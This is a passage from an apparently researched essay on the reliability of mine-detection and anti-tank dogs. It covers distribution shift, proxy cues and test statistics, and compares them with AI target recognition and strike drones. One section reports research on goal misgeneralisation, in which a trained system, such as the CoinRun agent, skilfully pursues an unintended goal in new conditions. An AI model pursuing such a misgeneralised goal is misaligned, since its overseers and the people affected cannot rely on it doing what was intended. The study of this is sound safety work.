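Waller places the field tests in North Africa, while Evans writes that the 228th Engineer Mine Detection Company took a hundred dogs to the Fifth Army in Italy in June 1944. According to Lemish, the company landed in North Africa before moving to Naples, which may explain the discrepancy. He also reports that the dogs found only about 30% of the mines in later tests, but it is unclear whether these are the tests Waller describes.

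The fall has several possible causes. The dogs faced typical German minefields, where the mines had been deliberately hidden. According to Lemish, they had also gone a long time without refresher training before they started work in Italy, so the dogs had changed as well as the conditions. Nobody had trained them to work under fire either, although it is unclear from either account whether there was any shelling during the September tests. Only the overall percentages are available, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

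### British mine dogs from 1943 to 1945

The British army decided to form dog platoons because of a trial in early 1943. Engineers buried ten targets along a kilometre of road, and the next day three dogs found nine of them in 32 minutes. A soldier with a metal detector took 22 minutes but found only four. With only ten targets, the dogs' result is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 56%.

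Four platoons of the Royal Engineers took dogs to north-west Europe in 1944. At Carpiquet airfield near Caen that summer, the dogs missed many mines, and a platoon commander lost a foot. The army thought heat and dust were partly to blame. The clearest figures come from a minefield that No. 2 Dogs Platoon helped clear in February 1945. The dogs found 112 of 545 improvised mines (21%), which the soldiers called picric pots after their explosive, and 100 of 333 other mines (30%). Overall, they found 24% of the 878 mines.

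This is a larger fall than the American one, and two of the usual explanations for the American failure do not fit it well. The British trained with rewards instead of shocks, and they accustomed the dogs to machine guns, heavy explosions and low-flying aircraft, according to the school's head trainer, H. S. Lloyd, whose account the Dog Law Reporter summarises. The dogs may never have encountered a picric pot in training, but they did hardly better with the other mines. The age of the mines is a plausible cause, since British officers observed that dogs found recently laid mines more easily, and those in the 1943 trial had been in the ground for one day. But the trial and the clearance differed in so many ways that this remains a guess.

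Lloyd wrote that a small percentage of the dogs could detect mines "almost faultlessly" at depths of 3 to 12 inches, however long the mines had been buried, and that the platoons found thousands. But he was writing about his own school, and the U.S. Army's 1973 manual, *Mine and Tunnel Dog Training and Employment*, describes the British effort as a failure like the American one. American tests from that period also make Lloyd's depths hard to believe. Romba (1974), in *A Study in Training Methodology of Mine Dogs*, put the limit for a small plastic mine buried for several months at half an inch of compacted soil, or about 2 inches of loose soil.

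### Tasks that suited the dogs

British engineers responded by changing the dogs' task. They judged dogs too unreliable for known minefields and instead used them to check places that might be mined and to find the edges of minefields. The dogs searched 155 miles of railway line, 73 miles of ground under power cables and 77,000 square yards of other land, and found 29 mines. Nobody seems to have counted the mines they missed, so the total is weak evidence of their accuracy. But the chief engineer of the Second Army wrote in December 1944 that dogs were the quickest way to locate a minefield and establish its limits.

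A dog that misses three mines out of four can be disastrous for clearing a minefield, which requires finding every mine, but tolerable for showing that a minefield exists, which requires finding only one. If a dog has a 24% chance of finding each mine and its misses are independent, the chance that it finds at least one of ten is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%. In reality the misses would tend to cluster, because the same dust or depth hides many mines at once, so the true figure would be lower.

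The Americans had their best results with scout dogs, which learned to warn silently of people. On the island of Morotai, the same autumn that the mine dogs failed, one platoon's dogs went on more than a hundred patrols. According to Waller, an infantry commander reported that the dogs always gave warning at 75 yards or more, and that no soldier became a casualty on a patrol with a scout dog. A commander's praise is weaker evidence than a count of buried mines. Scout dogs were also much less useful against the Germans, where the terrain hid infiltrators less well than jungle did.

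### Fifteen dogs in snow, grass and desert

A later American experiment comes much closer to a pure test of distribution shift, because the same dogs searched under four sets of conditions and stayed in practice throughout. Nolan and Gravitte (1977) report in *Mine-Detecting Canines* that an army laboratory laid out fifty lanes, each 3 metres wide, at each of two sites. The lanes were about 800 metres long at Fort McCoy in Wisconsin and about 400 metres long at Yuma in Arizona. A computer program chose where to place live mines without fuses, practice mines without explosive, and distractions such as filled holes, shell casings and human urine. The handlers did not know the positions, and the scorers learned them only as a run began. The results cover fifteen dogs trained with food rewards.

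| Test | Conditions | Live mines found |
|---|---|---|
| Fort McCoy, Wisconsin, February–March 1975 | Snow 30 to 60 cm deep | About 12% |
| Fort McCoy, May–June 1975 | Grass and trees, mild weather | 70.1% |
| Yuma, Arizona, October 1975 | Bare desert, mines in the ground for under two weeks | 67.3% |
| Yuma, June 1976 | The same site eight months later, over 40 °C | 85.7% |

In Nolan and Gravitte's analysis of variance, differences between the four tests account for 90% of the variation in the scores (a sum of squares of 48,247 out of 53,714). Differences between the dogs account for 3%, which is no more than chance would produce. An officer could have predicted a dog's performance on patrol far better from the weather than from which dog it was. Part of the improvement may be due to experience, since the dogs had three tests behind them by June 1976. But experience can hardly explain a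 rise from 12% to 70% within three months, especially since the rate then dipped slightly in October.

Snow covered the scent and made it hard for the dogs to move. Some cut their paws on the crust until they bled, and occasionally a handler half dragged a dog along the lane. The snow therefore affected both what the dogs could smell and how willing they were to work, whereas with a camera it would have affected only the input.

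The two tests at Yuma complicate the British observation about age, because the dogs there did better when the mines had been in the ground longer. Nolan and Gravitte suggest that the digging had left distracting smells all over the site in October, and that by June more of the explosive's vapour had soaked up through the soil. "Fresh" and "old" are therefore too crude, and the invented dog that finds 95% of one and 40% of the other is a simplification, since its trainers would also need to know the soil, the weather and how the mines were laid. Even the time of day can matter. Evans describes trials near Kabul in 2002 and 2003 in which the dogs' success changed during a single morning as the humidity fell.

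Over the four tests, the dogs alerted 903 times to live mines and 1,144 times to something else. Most of the false alerts were at places where the testers had put nothing, though some of those places may have held remains of explosives from earlier use of the ranges.

The laboratory also tried a standard metal detector at Fort McCoy. In the spring it found 50% of one type of plastic mine and 44% of another, though it should normally have found neither. The crew that buried the mines had left the metal safety clips on, but soldiers remove the clip when they arm a real mine. The detector's score was misleading even though it couldn't learn or forget, because the test mines differed from real ones in metal content, the only property it could sense.

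None of the four tests included gunfire. Nolan and Gravitte concluded that dogs were the best mine detectors then available, but conceded that nobody had tested whether they would work during a battle.

### What a trial without failures proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

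(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 10%, and after 300 it is probably below 1%. A dog would have had to find 29 mines in a row to demonstrate the 90% success rate that the American engineers required. The British trial of 1943 had ten targets, so even a perfect score would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

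The calculation requires the number of trials. Gulik reported that the dogs at Kubinka dived under moving tanks "without fail" but did not give that number, so the report supports no bound. The trials must also be independent. Thirty runs by one dog over one field on one afternoon are much weaker evidence than thirty runs by different dogs in different places, because whatever helps the dog on the first run probably helps it on the others. Software has an advantage because every copy of a frozen model behaves alike, so tests of one copy count for all of them. The test inputs must still differ, however, because nearly identical photographs of the same tank are not independent trials.

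A more serious limit is that 3/n bounds only e_P(f), the error under trial conditions, and not e_Q(f). Suppose a weapon passes 300 trials, but 20% of the situations it will meet in the field are of a kind that was never tested. Even if the other 80% match the trials exactly, the bound on its failure rate in the field is 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or about 21%. Another 3,000 trials of the old kind would lower that to just over 20%. Ten trials of the new kind might be more useful than those 3,000. The same limit applies to a weapons review, the legal check of a new weapon before use, to the extent that it relies on trials.

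### Target recognition by machines

Engineers met the same problem with software. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program, according to the news site Defense One. The program had done well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence was 90%. Simpson offered the example as a warning at a conference and gave no sample sizes, so the figures are only rough.

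The effect of a change in viewing angle is now much better documented. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to distinguish forty types of civilian vehicle in radar images, a task in which guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Networks trained at a single downward viewing angle were right 83 to 89% of the time when tested at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, to 39% at 30 degrees and to 26% at 45 degrees. Simpson's 25% is about what one would expect from a large change of angle, although his program and sensors were different.

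More variety in the training data did not help by itself. When Shaya spread the same number of training images over two or three angles instead of one, accuracy still depended mainly on the gap to the nearest training angle. Filling only some of the gaps could even lower accuracy on the remaining types. Accuracy was 22.4% when every type had a gap of 45 degrees. When most types had training images at the tested angle, accuracy on the few that did not fell to 9%, because the network mostly misclassified them as types that did. An army with good images of enemy vehicles and poor ones of buses might therefore get a system that labels buses as enemy vehicles.

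Changing the scene reduced accuracy even more. Networks that were 96.8% accurate in the two simple landscapes where they had trained were only 22.8% accurate among factories, streets and woods. Part of this drop was due to a proxy cue, since the networks relied on the background as well as the vehicle. Both sets contained the same forty types of vehicle, so new kinds of target can't explain the drop. However, these were radar images of parked civilian vehicles that no enemy was trying to hide, and a military system may have far more training data.

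Results on real combat footage are rarer. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO used a general-purpose image model to classify 289 pictures of military vehicles, taken from three publicly available videos from Ukraine. The categories were broad, such as truck, armoured personnel carrier and self-propelled artillery. The model was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, a difference the researchers attribute to video quality. They had not trained the model for this task and were not trying to build the best classifier, so the figures do not describe the performance of any weapon in service. They do show that a user who did not know what kind of video came next could not rely on the average to predict the model's accuracy on it.

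A user in the field usually has no list of correct answers to check a model against, and the model's own confidence is an unreliable substitute when conditions differ from training. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that one common family of methods for estimating a radar detector's accuracy from its own outputs tends to overestimate that accuracy under distribution shift. The paper proposes a correction that compares those outputs with the proportions of each class in the training data. Simpson's program, which reported 90% confidence but was right a quarter of the time, had the same fault in an extreme form.

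For weapons in combat, the available figures are nearly always hit rates, which reflect recognition errors along with every other kind of failure. The best-known recent case is the HX-2, a strike drone with AI targeting made by the German company Helsing. Helsing gives hit rates "close to or at 100 percent" for trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya, according to Europarabct, while in data from Ukraine the drone reached its target in five of fourteen missions. This drop resembles the one from nine mines in ten to one in four. But the published accounts of the trials omit the number of flights, and with only fourteen missions, the true rate in Ukraine could have been anywhere from 13 to 65%.

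It is also unclear how much of the fall came from failure to recognise targets. The German newspaper WELT, whose report Militarnyi summarises, blamed unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources described drones that failed to launch, and jamming near the front that cut the link to the operator. The launch failures are not evidence about the drones' image model. The jamming was a change in conditions, since a trial range in Kenya is unlikely to have had Russian jammers.

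Helsing rejects much of this. In a January 2026 statement, it called the frontline tests successful and said the unit that ran them had asked for more than 1,000 further drones. Later reports give higher hit rates. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade said about 80% of launched drones hit, according to Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, which relays a video by a Ukrainian state outlet. UNITED24 Media reported that in a 2026 US Army exercise in Lithuania, 15 of 17 drones hit and the other two were near misses. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 5 of 14 and 15 of 17. But an exercise is closer to a trial than to the front, and the 80% figure leaves out drones that never launched. The improvement may be real, but its size can't be determined from these numbers.

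Other drone makers in Ukraine have tried to bring training closer to combat by retraining publicly available models on footage from the front, which moves P towards Q. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets 70 to 80% of the time, against 10 to 20% without it, according to Breaking Defense (2025). DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 20 to 80%, in one brigade's preliminary data on a vision module that costs about $70.

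These gains come mostly from keeping a drone on course after its radio link fails, not from better target recognition. A human pilot has normally chosen the target already. The comparison is with piloted drones that lose their link on the way to the target, since jamming brings down at least half of the small ones before they arrive. The 80% figure also comes largely from developers. Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising a Forbes article, reported it alongside mixed results from field tests by a drone commander in Ukraine's National Guard.

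## Learning the wrong cue

A trainer can reward only what a dog does, and several rules can lead to the same action. A dog that crawls under the practice tank at every feeding may have learned to go under tanks, to go under that tank, or to return to wherever it last found food. The trainer sees the same crawl and gives the same food whichever rule the dog has learned, so the reward cannot strengthen one rule over the others.

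Let f be the rule the trainer intended, and g a different rule that gives the same response in every situation that occurs in training. Both then have the same expected error there, e_P(f) = e_P(g), however many practice runs the trainer adds. On the battlefield they can differ only in situations where they call for different responses:

|e_Q(f) − e_Q(g)| ≤ Q(f(x) ≠ g(x))

If the rules disagree in 30% of battle situations, the error rate of a dog that learned g may be up to 30 percentage points higher than its trainer expects, even after a faultless record in training. To find out which rule the dog follows, someone has to test it in a situation where the rules disagree.

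### Three rules the anti-tank dogs could have learned

| Rule | A Soviet and a German tank, equally close | Only an unfamiliar German tank | No tank, but a place where the dog has eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go under a tank | Runs to either | Goes under it | Ignores the place |
| Go under this tank (the practice vehicle or its type) | Runs to the Soviet one, if it trained on that type | Ignores it | Ignores the place |
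| Go where food has been | Ignores both | Ignores it | Runs to the place |

The dogs that blew up under German vehicles in 1941 had probably never eaten under one, so they are unlikely to have learned the strict rule "go under this tank". The later Soviet ban on using dogs alongside Soviet tanks fits either of the first two rules. Vinogradsky's dogs, which ran back to the trenches, may have been returning to where they had found food, since handlers also fed their dogs at the front. But shellfire would also have driven them back. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to release a hungry dog when there was no shellfire, with a tank ahead of it and the trench behind.

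No known record describes a dog choosing between a Soviet and a German tank at the same distance, with neither firing. That would be the most useful observation. If the dog kept running to the Soviet tank, it would be following a proxy cue, such as that tank's shape, noise or smell.

### Mine dogs that looked for digging

American researchers did arrange such choices for mine dogs. *Tactics in the Development of Mine Detector Dogs*, written by Romba around 1970, describes how he first trained four dogs on imitation mines, which were cloth bundles holding pieces of a real mine, explosive powder, metal and wire. He threw eight bundles into the brush beside 150 yards of dirt road. On average, the dogs found only one to three of them, but when he ran the dogs back along the same road, they found nearly all of them.

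Romba suspected that the dogs were smelling the places where a dog had already sat. He sent all four over one course in turn and varied which went first. The first dog did no better than before, while the second, third and fourth made perfect or nearly perfect runs. In another test, he moved each mine 3 to 8 feet after the first dog had sat beside it. The next dog searched hard around the spot where the first had sat and showed little interest in the mine until it was within about two feet of the dog.

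Pooling the results would have hidden this. If the first dog finds two of eight mines and each of the others finds all eight, the four together find 26 of 32, or 81%. That would have met the 80% standard the army later set for mine dogs, although none of the dogs could find more than a quarter of the mines on fresh ground.

Further tests showed what else fully trained dogs relied on. A man walked quickly along a trail and dropped grenades two or three feet to the side, in plain view and without digging. The dogs found 30% of them. In a test of eight dogs, Romba also dug holes, burying milk cartons, bottles and cans in some and leaving others empty. Five dogs sat at the buried rubbish. All eight found the empty holes, and four sat at them.

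In his 1974 report, Romba concluded that most of the army's mine dogs followed the scent of people and of disturbed earth and plants to its source and sat there, whether or not there was a mine. Such a dog misses few freshly buried mines but gives many false alerts. Other dogs followed the same scents but then checked for a foreign object, and sat at a cigarette packet as readily as at a mine. The trainers had used random mixtures of many kinds of mines and mine parts so that the dogs would learn what these had in common, but the feature they all shared was that somebody had just put them there.

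Romba did not report how many dogs followed each strategy. His test with empty holes used only eight dogs, and a result of four out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16 to 84% among all mine dogs. The experiments that varied the order of the dogs are more convincing, because the same dogs did well or badly depending on whether another dog had gone first.

The avoidance training used in the Second World War had probably made the problem worse. A dog that expects a shock stops at the first warning sign. Romba pointed out that if that sign is loose earth, the dog sits down there and never goes on to find out whether there is a mine.

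In a real war, a dog that has learned the wrong cue can still find mines, because an enemy who lays them also leaves footprints and loose soil. According to Romba, 14 dogs that the army sent to Vietnam for six months responded correctly to 76 explosive devices and tripwires and had 12 confirmed misses. Several of the missed devices had been in place for a long time, which would be expected if the dogs relied on traces that fade. The true number of misses may be higher than 12, because nobody could count the devices that both the dogs and the soldiers missed.

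### Contaminated lanes

The U.S. Army's 1973 manual contains many precautions against such cues. After several days, a training lane smelled of people and animals and was full of refilled holes, so units were to change areas twice a week. Partly for this reason, a course with fifty dogs needed about 5,000 acres. Two dogs were never to use the same lane, because the second might sit wherever the first had sat. A person hiding a mine beside the trail had to circle widely and approach the spot from the far side, so that the dog could not follow his track. The manual also forbade regular patterns such as left, right, centre, which a dog would quickly learn.

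Handlers laid the lanes for one another, because a handler who had buried the mines himself might unconsciously signal their positions to his dog, and the dog would also recognise his scent at each one. In later stages, whoever had laid the lane could walk along to confirm the positions, but he was not to give any hint before the dog responded.

The manual's "decoys" were people hiding near the trail. Dogs earned a reward for noticing them too, but instructors were to use decoys sparingly, because strangers interest a dog more than mines do and it might start searching for people instead. The tunnel exercises were less careful. The manual recommended disturbing the earth in the practice holes before each use and suggested adding a piece of recently worn clothing. Dogs therefore earned food for detecting disturbed earth and human scent, which Romba blamed for their false alerts on minefields.

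### The dispute over Solly Zuckerman's trials

British scientists had reached a harsher verdict in the 1950s. *In Dogs We Trust?* (Kirk 2013) reconstructs their work from the papers of Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist who later became the government's chief scientific adviser. An earlier experiment had shown how hard it was to establish even which sense the dogs used. In 1946 and 1947 an army veterinary officer, Major Cawthorne, cut the olfactory nerves of four trained mine dogs and gave two others a sham operation. The four found mines almost as well as before. They ignored odours that normally distress dogs but reacted normally to a bitch in season, so they may have kept some sense of smell.

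The War Office then turned to Zuckerman, who told it not to assume that dogs could find mines. From 1951 his assistants tested dogs on rows of four covered wells lined with breezeblock, which removed any trace of digging. The dogs could tell which wells held mines, blocks of wood or metal, or glass dishes. They could also find a lump of breezeblock inside a breezeblock well, which should have been impossible by smell. The team first suspected that full wells sounded different from empty ones, but recordings showed little if any difference. In other trials the dogs did better when fans blew air towards a well and worse when they blew it away, so Zuckerman decided that the dogs were using smell after all.

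His assistants then buried mines in open ground in the usual way and added dummy sites, where they disturbed the soil but buried nothing. The dogs did worse than at the wells. For another test, the assistants stripped the topsoil from a whole field, laid the mines, put the soil back and smoothed it. The dogs were of no practical value in that field. In 1956 Zuckerman concluded that dogs were useless for detecting mines and reacted mostly to recently disturbed soil.

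The results from the dummy sites and the stripped field are good evidence that these dogs relied on signs of digging, and they agree with what Romba found later. They don't show as clearly that no dog can smell a buried mine, because fresh earth may mask the mine's odour in a field where all the soil has just been turned over. Outside the snow tests, Nolan and Gravitte's dogs later found well over half of the live mines, on lanes that also contained filled holes without mines.

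Zuckerman's repeated swapping of handlers may also have lowered the scores. He wanted any dog to work with any man, but the dogs' success collapsed and he had to stop the exchanges. In *Insights from the field*, a present-day handler says that a dog, unlike a gun, doesn't work the same way for everyone. Romba did find that 14 of 17 mine dogs would work with a stranger after a minute together, but they only had to walk purposefully down 50 yards of practice trail.

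An American team under the parapsychologist Joseph Rhine was working on the same question. Rhine buried mines under shallow seawater on a Californian beach and did not tell the dogs' handlers where they were. The dogs did well at first, and then their results fell below chance. Rhine took this pattern as a sign of extrasensory perception, which he believed always faded this way, though a lucky start would produce the same pattern. The army stopped paying for the work in 1953, but Rhine continued to believe that a well-matched dog and handler could find mines.

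The dispute became public in 1982, after the Falklands War, when Zuckerman wrote that "dogs can never be the mine hunter's best friend", although his trials do not justify the word "never". Peter Norbury, who had commanded one of the British dog platoons in 1944 and 1945, replied that his dogs had found mines consistently, and offered his intact feet as proof. His escape from injury does not show that the dogs were reliable, and another platoon commander had lost a foot at Carpiquet.

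### Places and people as cues

A dog can also learn not to expect explosives in a particular place. Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel (2005), in *The role of context specificity in learning*, tested seven highly trained explosives dogs on two very similar paths. Path A always had five hidden explosives and path B had none. Within a few sessions, the dogs searched path B much less keenly. The researchers then hid one explosive on path B every fourth day, and the dogs were significantly less likely to find it than they had been to find those on path A.

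On a new path, C, with one explosive every fourth day, the same dogs searched harder and found more, so the low number of targets was not the main reason. It also showed that their noses and training were intact. The researchers then tried to restore the dogs' interest in path B by hiding an explosive there every day for twelve days, but the dogs did not return to normal. They had learned that path B had no explosives, which was true until the researchers began hiding them there. A dog that has searched the same clean road for weeks may therefore be more likely to miss the first mine on it.

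People also provide cues. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to count but was reacting to small movements by his trainer and onlookers. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested whether handlers' beliefs have a similar effect on detection dogs. The study took 18 certified dog teams from law-enforcement agencies to a church that neither dogs nor handlers had visited before. The handlers were told that each of four rooms might contain up to three targets and that red paper marked a target in two of them. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives. One had only the paper, another had hidden sausage and tennis balls, a third had paper marking the spot where sausage and tennis balls were hidden, and the fourth had none of these.

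Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes each time (UC Davis, 2011). The 144 searches produced 225 alerts, all of them false. In the marked rooms, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and the paper influenced where alerts occurred more than the sausage and balls did.

However, the average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, although searches without any alert were more common where there was no paper. The paper seems mainly to have changed where the alerts occurred. Every handler had reason to expect a target in every room, so the experiment cannot show how many false alerts there would have been without that expectation. An observer recorded an alert when the handler reported one. Some dogs may have sat down because of an unconscious signal from the handler, and some handlers may have seen an alert that never happened. Lit, a former dog handler,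 wanted someone to repeat the study on video to look for such signals.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Some of these failures resemble what machine learning researchers call goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues, in new conditions, an aim that matched the intended one only in training. An anti-tank dog that runs through gunfire, crawls under a Soviet tank and sets off its charge still has its skills, unlike one that no longer dares to crawl under a tank after a month without practice. The mine dogs that tracked down Romba's empty holes had also kept their skills. "Aim" here describes only a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about what a dog or a program has in mind.

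More practice of the same kind can restore a lost skill, but it only strengthens a wrong rule. A weapon that has lost its skill will often miss, while one that has learned the wrong rule may accurately hit the wrong object.

The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They trained a system to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of the screen and has to get past pits, obstacles and monsters. The system was rewarded for reaching a coin. The program-generated levels varied, but the coin always lay at the far right end. Once the system had become good at the game, the researchers put the coin in random places. The system still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end, where there was no longer any reward. During training, going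 to the end had earned the same score as going to the coin.

They also varied how often the coin was somewhere else during training. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure. This is an easy remedy for a computer that plays huge numbers of levels, but 2% of a dog's 300 practice runs is only six.

Rare exceptions in training may not be enough to correct a wrong aim. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares two training objectives. The usual one maximises average reward. Suppose the best possible reward in each level is 1, and the intended aim and the wrong one lead to different results in only 0.1% of levels. The wrong aim then lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of the best average may never correct it. The alternative minimises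 regret, the gap between what the system earned and what it could have earned, in the situations where that gap is largest. Under this objective, the wrong aim produces a regret of up to 1, however rare those levels are.

In experiments with small maze-like worlds, ordinary training on randomly varied levels produced goal misgeneralisation, while regret-based methods were more robust to it, though not in every case. These methods need a simulator that can produce situations that reveal the wrong goal. If the simulator can only place the coin at the end of the level, no scoring rule will help.

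Shaya's 2026 radar networks relied partly on the landscape behind a vehicle. This is an example of a proxy cue, but not clearly of goal misgeneralisation, because a network that only labels pictures does not pursue a goal. It would become part of such a failure if engineers connected it to a drone that flew skilfully to whatever the network mislabelled.

### The neural network that learned the weather

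The most popular story about proxy cues in machines also involves tanks. In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's version, published in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), the US Army trained an early neural network to recognise tanks partly hidden among trees. The network did well on its training photographs and on others the researchers had held back, but it failed completely on new photographs of the same woods. Someone finally noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

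The Dreyfus brothers gave no names, date or report. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, collects many versions of the story, and their details differ. In some, the network learns the time of day or a difference in the film, and in others it has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. In 1964 the engineers Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall did describe a system for finding tanks in aerial photographs, but their paper does not contain the failure. Branwen thinks the story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s whether something like this could have happened. If so, people who retold the story turned a possible error into a real one.

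The weather story resembles the one about Soviet dogs and diesel. In both, a simple hidden cue causes a surprising failure, and neither story comes with a record of the test that would have revealed the cue. The diesel story is less credible, because some of the evidence on Soviet training vehicles contradicts it, while the weather story only lacks support. The weather story is also more instructive. In the story, the network passes a test on new pictures because they come from the same two days as the training set. Engineers routinely hold back some examples for testing, but this gives no protection against a cue that is present in all the examples.

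Documented cases could replace it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses well. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a widely used collection carried a photographer's tag in the corner, and the classifier was relying on the tag. It no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a car a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture.

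### Varied training, decoys and blind tests

The direct remedy is to break the link between the cue and the target. In 1974 Romba laid human scent, loose earth and crushed plants along the trail, sometimes with a target and sometimes without. Dogs could use these scents to begin a search, but got no reward for sitting where there was no target. He had earlier designed an experimental minefield with permanent ceramic sleeves in the ground. Trainers would lower containers of soil into the sleeves, with or without a mine inside, so nobody would have to dig. The person changing the containers would lie on a cart 14 inches above the ground to avoid leaving footprints.

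Soviet trainers could have done something similar by leaving food under German tanks and none under Soviet ones. But they would have needed enough German tanks of different types, or the dogs might have learned to recognise one particular vehicle.

Empty practice runs teach a dog to keep searching when targets are rare. In *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules*, DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues gradually reduced the share of trials with a target from 90% to 20% for one group of working dogs and kept it at 90% for another. In later tests, with targets in 10% of trials or fewer, the first group was right 93% of the time and the second 82%. These scores count correct reports that there is no target, so a dog that never alerted would have scored at least 90%. The share of targets found is more informative, and the gradually trained dogs also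 did better on that in the laboratory version of the experiment. Few handlers train this way. The paper cites a survey of 38 professional handlers in which 75% ran at most one empty search per session.

Another option is to plant known targets where the dogs work so that they keep finding something. According to Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues, in *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies*, this slows the decline but is often difficult to organise and can be dangerous. They therefore trained dogs to respond to a harmless odour as well. DeChant and colleagues report that placing this odour along a path without explosives was enough to keep the dogs searching.

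In a blind test, the handler does not know where the targets are, and in a double-blind test neither does anyone else present. This removes the human signals that Clever Hans relied on, but not cues in the ground. A dog that looks for loose earth will pass a double-blind test if every hole in the field contains a mine, so a tester also needs decoys such as empty holes.

All these remedies require someone to think of the cue first, and a remedy can introduce new cues. Zuckerman's wells eliminated digging, but his team then wondered whether the dogs could hear the difference. In Romba's 1974 training, the main faults were badly timed rewards and trainers who gave hints before the dogs had chosen, and he ended the study without fully trained dogs. Removing a proxy cue can also leave a dog with too little information to find the target. Romba's dogs, for example, mostly walked past grenades that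 lay in plain view.

Trainers can vary many properties of a target and still overlook one, such as its quantity. *An Evaluation of Detection Dog Generalization* (2021) investigated why two certified dogs had failed to detect 13 kilograms of explosive. In tests, seven dog teams all alerted to their usual training sample, but none alerted to the 13 kilograms. Most dogs recognised a 30-gram sample of the same explosive, but even after training on it, most still did not respond to the full quantity, because they had learned the smell of a small amount. The researchers found that dogs could be trained to alert to large amounts.

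The test can itself become a proxy if people train for it. "We train for evaluation standards," an evaluator says in *Expert Perspectives on the Performance of Explosive Detection Canines*, complaining that teams practise with a block of explosive in a car door, where no bomber would put it. More realistic practice helps. In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, brief training with sealed parcels raised the detection rate of thirteen teams from 27% to 61%, though five of the teams did not improve.

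## Fear, instinct and enemy countermeasures

A mine dog that has learned exactly what its trainer intended can still fail in battle, because training adds a habit without removing the animal's other tendencies. Suppose the trained habit has strength T and the strongest competing tendency has strength C. The dog does its job as long as T is greater than C. On a quiet training ground C might be 1, so a dog with a T of 2 and a dog with a T of 10 both get perfect scores. If shellfire raises C to 5, only the second dog keeps searching. These numbers are invented, since nobody can measure fear and habit on one scale, but they illustrate why a perfect score in calm conditions is weak evidence of how a dog will behave under fire.

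Fear, or an inborn behaviour that returns despite training, can compete with what an animal has been taught, and an enemy can provoke either on purpose. This differs from learning a wrong cue, which can mislead a dog even on a quiet field. A frightened dog usually works properly again once it has calmed down.

### Dogs under shellfire

In January 1945 the veterinary officer of the 228th Engineer Mine Detection Company, the American unit that took a hundred dogs to Italy, wrote that dogs under fire were "absolutely worthless as sentries, messengers or mine detectors". He said they quickly became neurotic and that shellfire could drive them mad with fear. Dog Law Reporter quotes the passage from Lemish's history. The officer was writing about dogs in general, but those he knew best had learned their work through electric shocks and had never practised under fire. The Soviet anti-tank dogs that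 ran from gunfire in 1941 showed the same fear, but they were more dangerous because they carried explosives.

British trainers "battle inoculated" their dogs against gunfire and explosions. They also set out tethered rabbits, sheep, lumps of meat and bitches in heat so the dogs could practise ignoring temptations.

The Rescorla–Wagner formula gives a rough idea of what practice with harmless explosions can achieve and why the effect may not last. Let V be how strongly a dog expects harm when it hears an explosion. Each explosion moves V a fraction αβ of the way toward λ, which is 0 if the explosion is harmless and 1 if it hurts the dog. If αβ is 0.1, a V of 0.5 falls to 0.45 after one harmless explosion and to about 0.06 after twenty. One shell that hurts the dog then raises V to about 0.15. Dogs probably learn faster than that from pain, so the real jump may be larger. The formula covers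 only learned fear, and a dog's startle at a loud bang is partly inborn. Still, enemy explosions can hurt the dog, so time at the front may gradually undo the training.

Nobody seems to have compared inoculated and uninoculated dogs under the same fire. The poor British results of February 1945 don't settle the matter, because it is unclear whether anyone was shelling the minefield while the dogs searched.

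### War elephants at Raphia and Zama

After Alexander the Great fought against war elephants in India in 326 BC, Mediterranean armies began using them. A driver sat on the animal's neck and steered it with a goad, and soldiers often fought from a tower on its back. Generals used elephants to frighten horses and break up lines of infantry.

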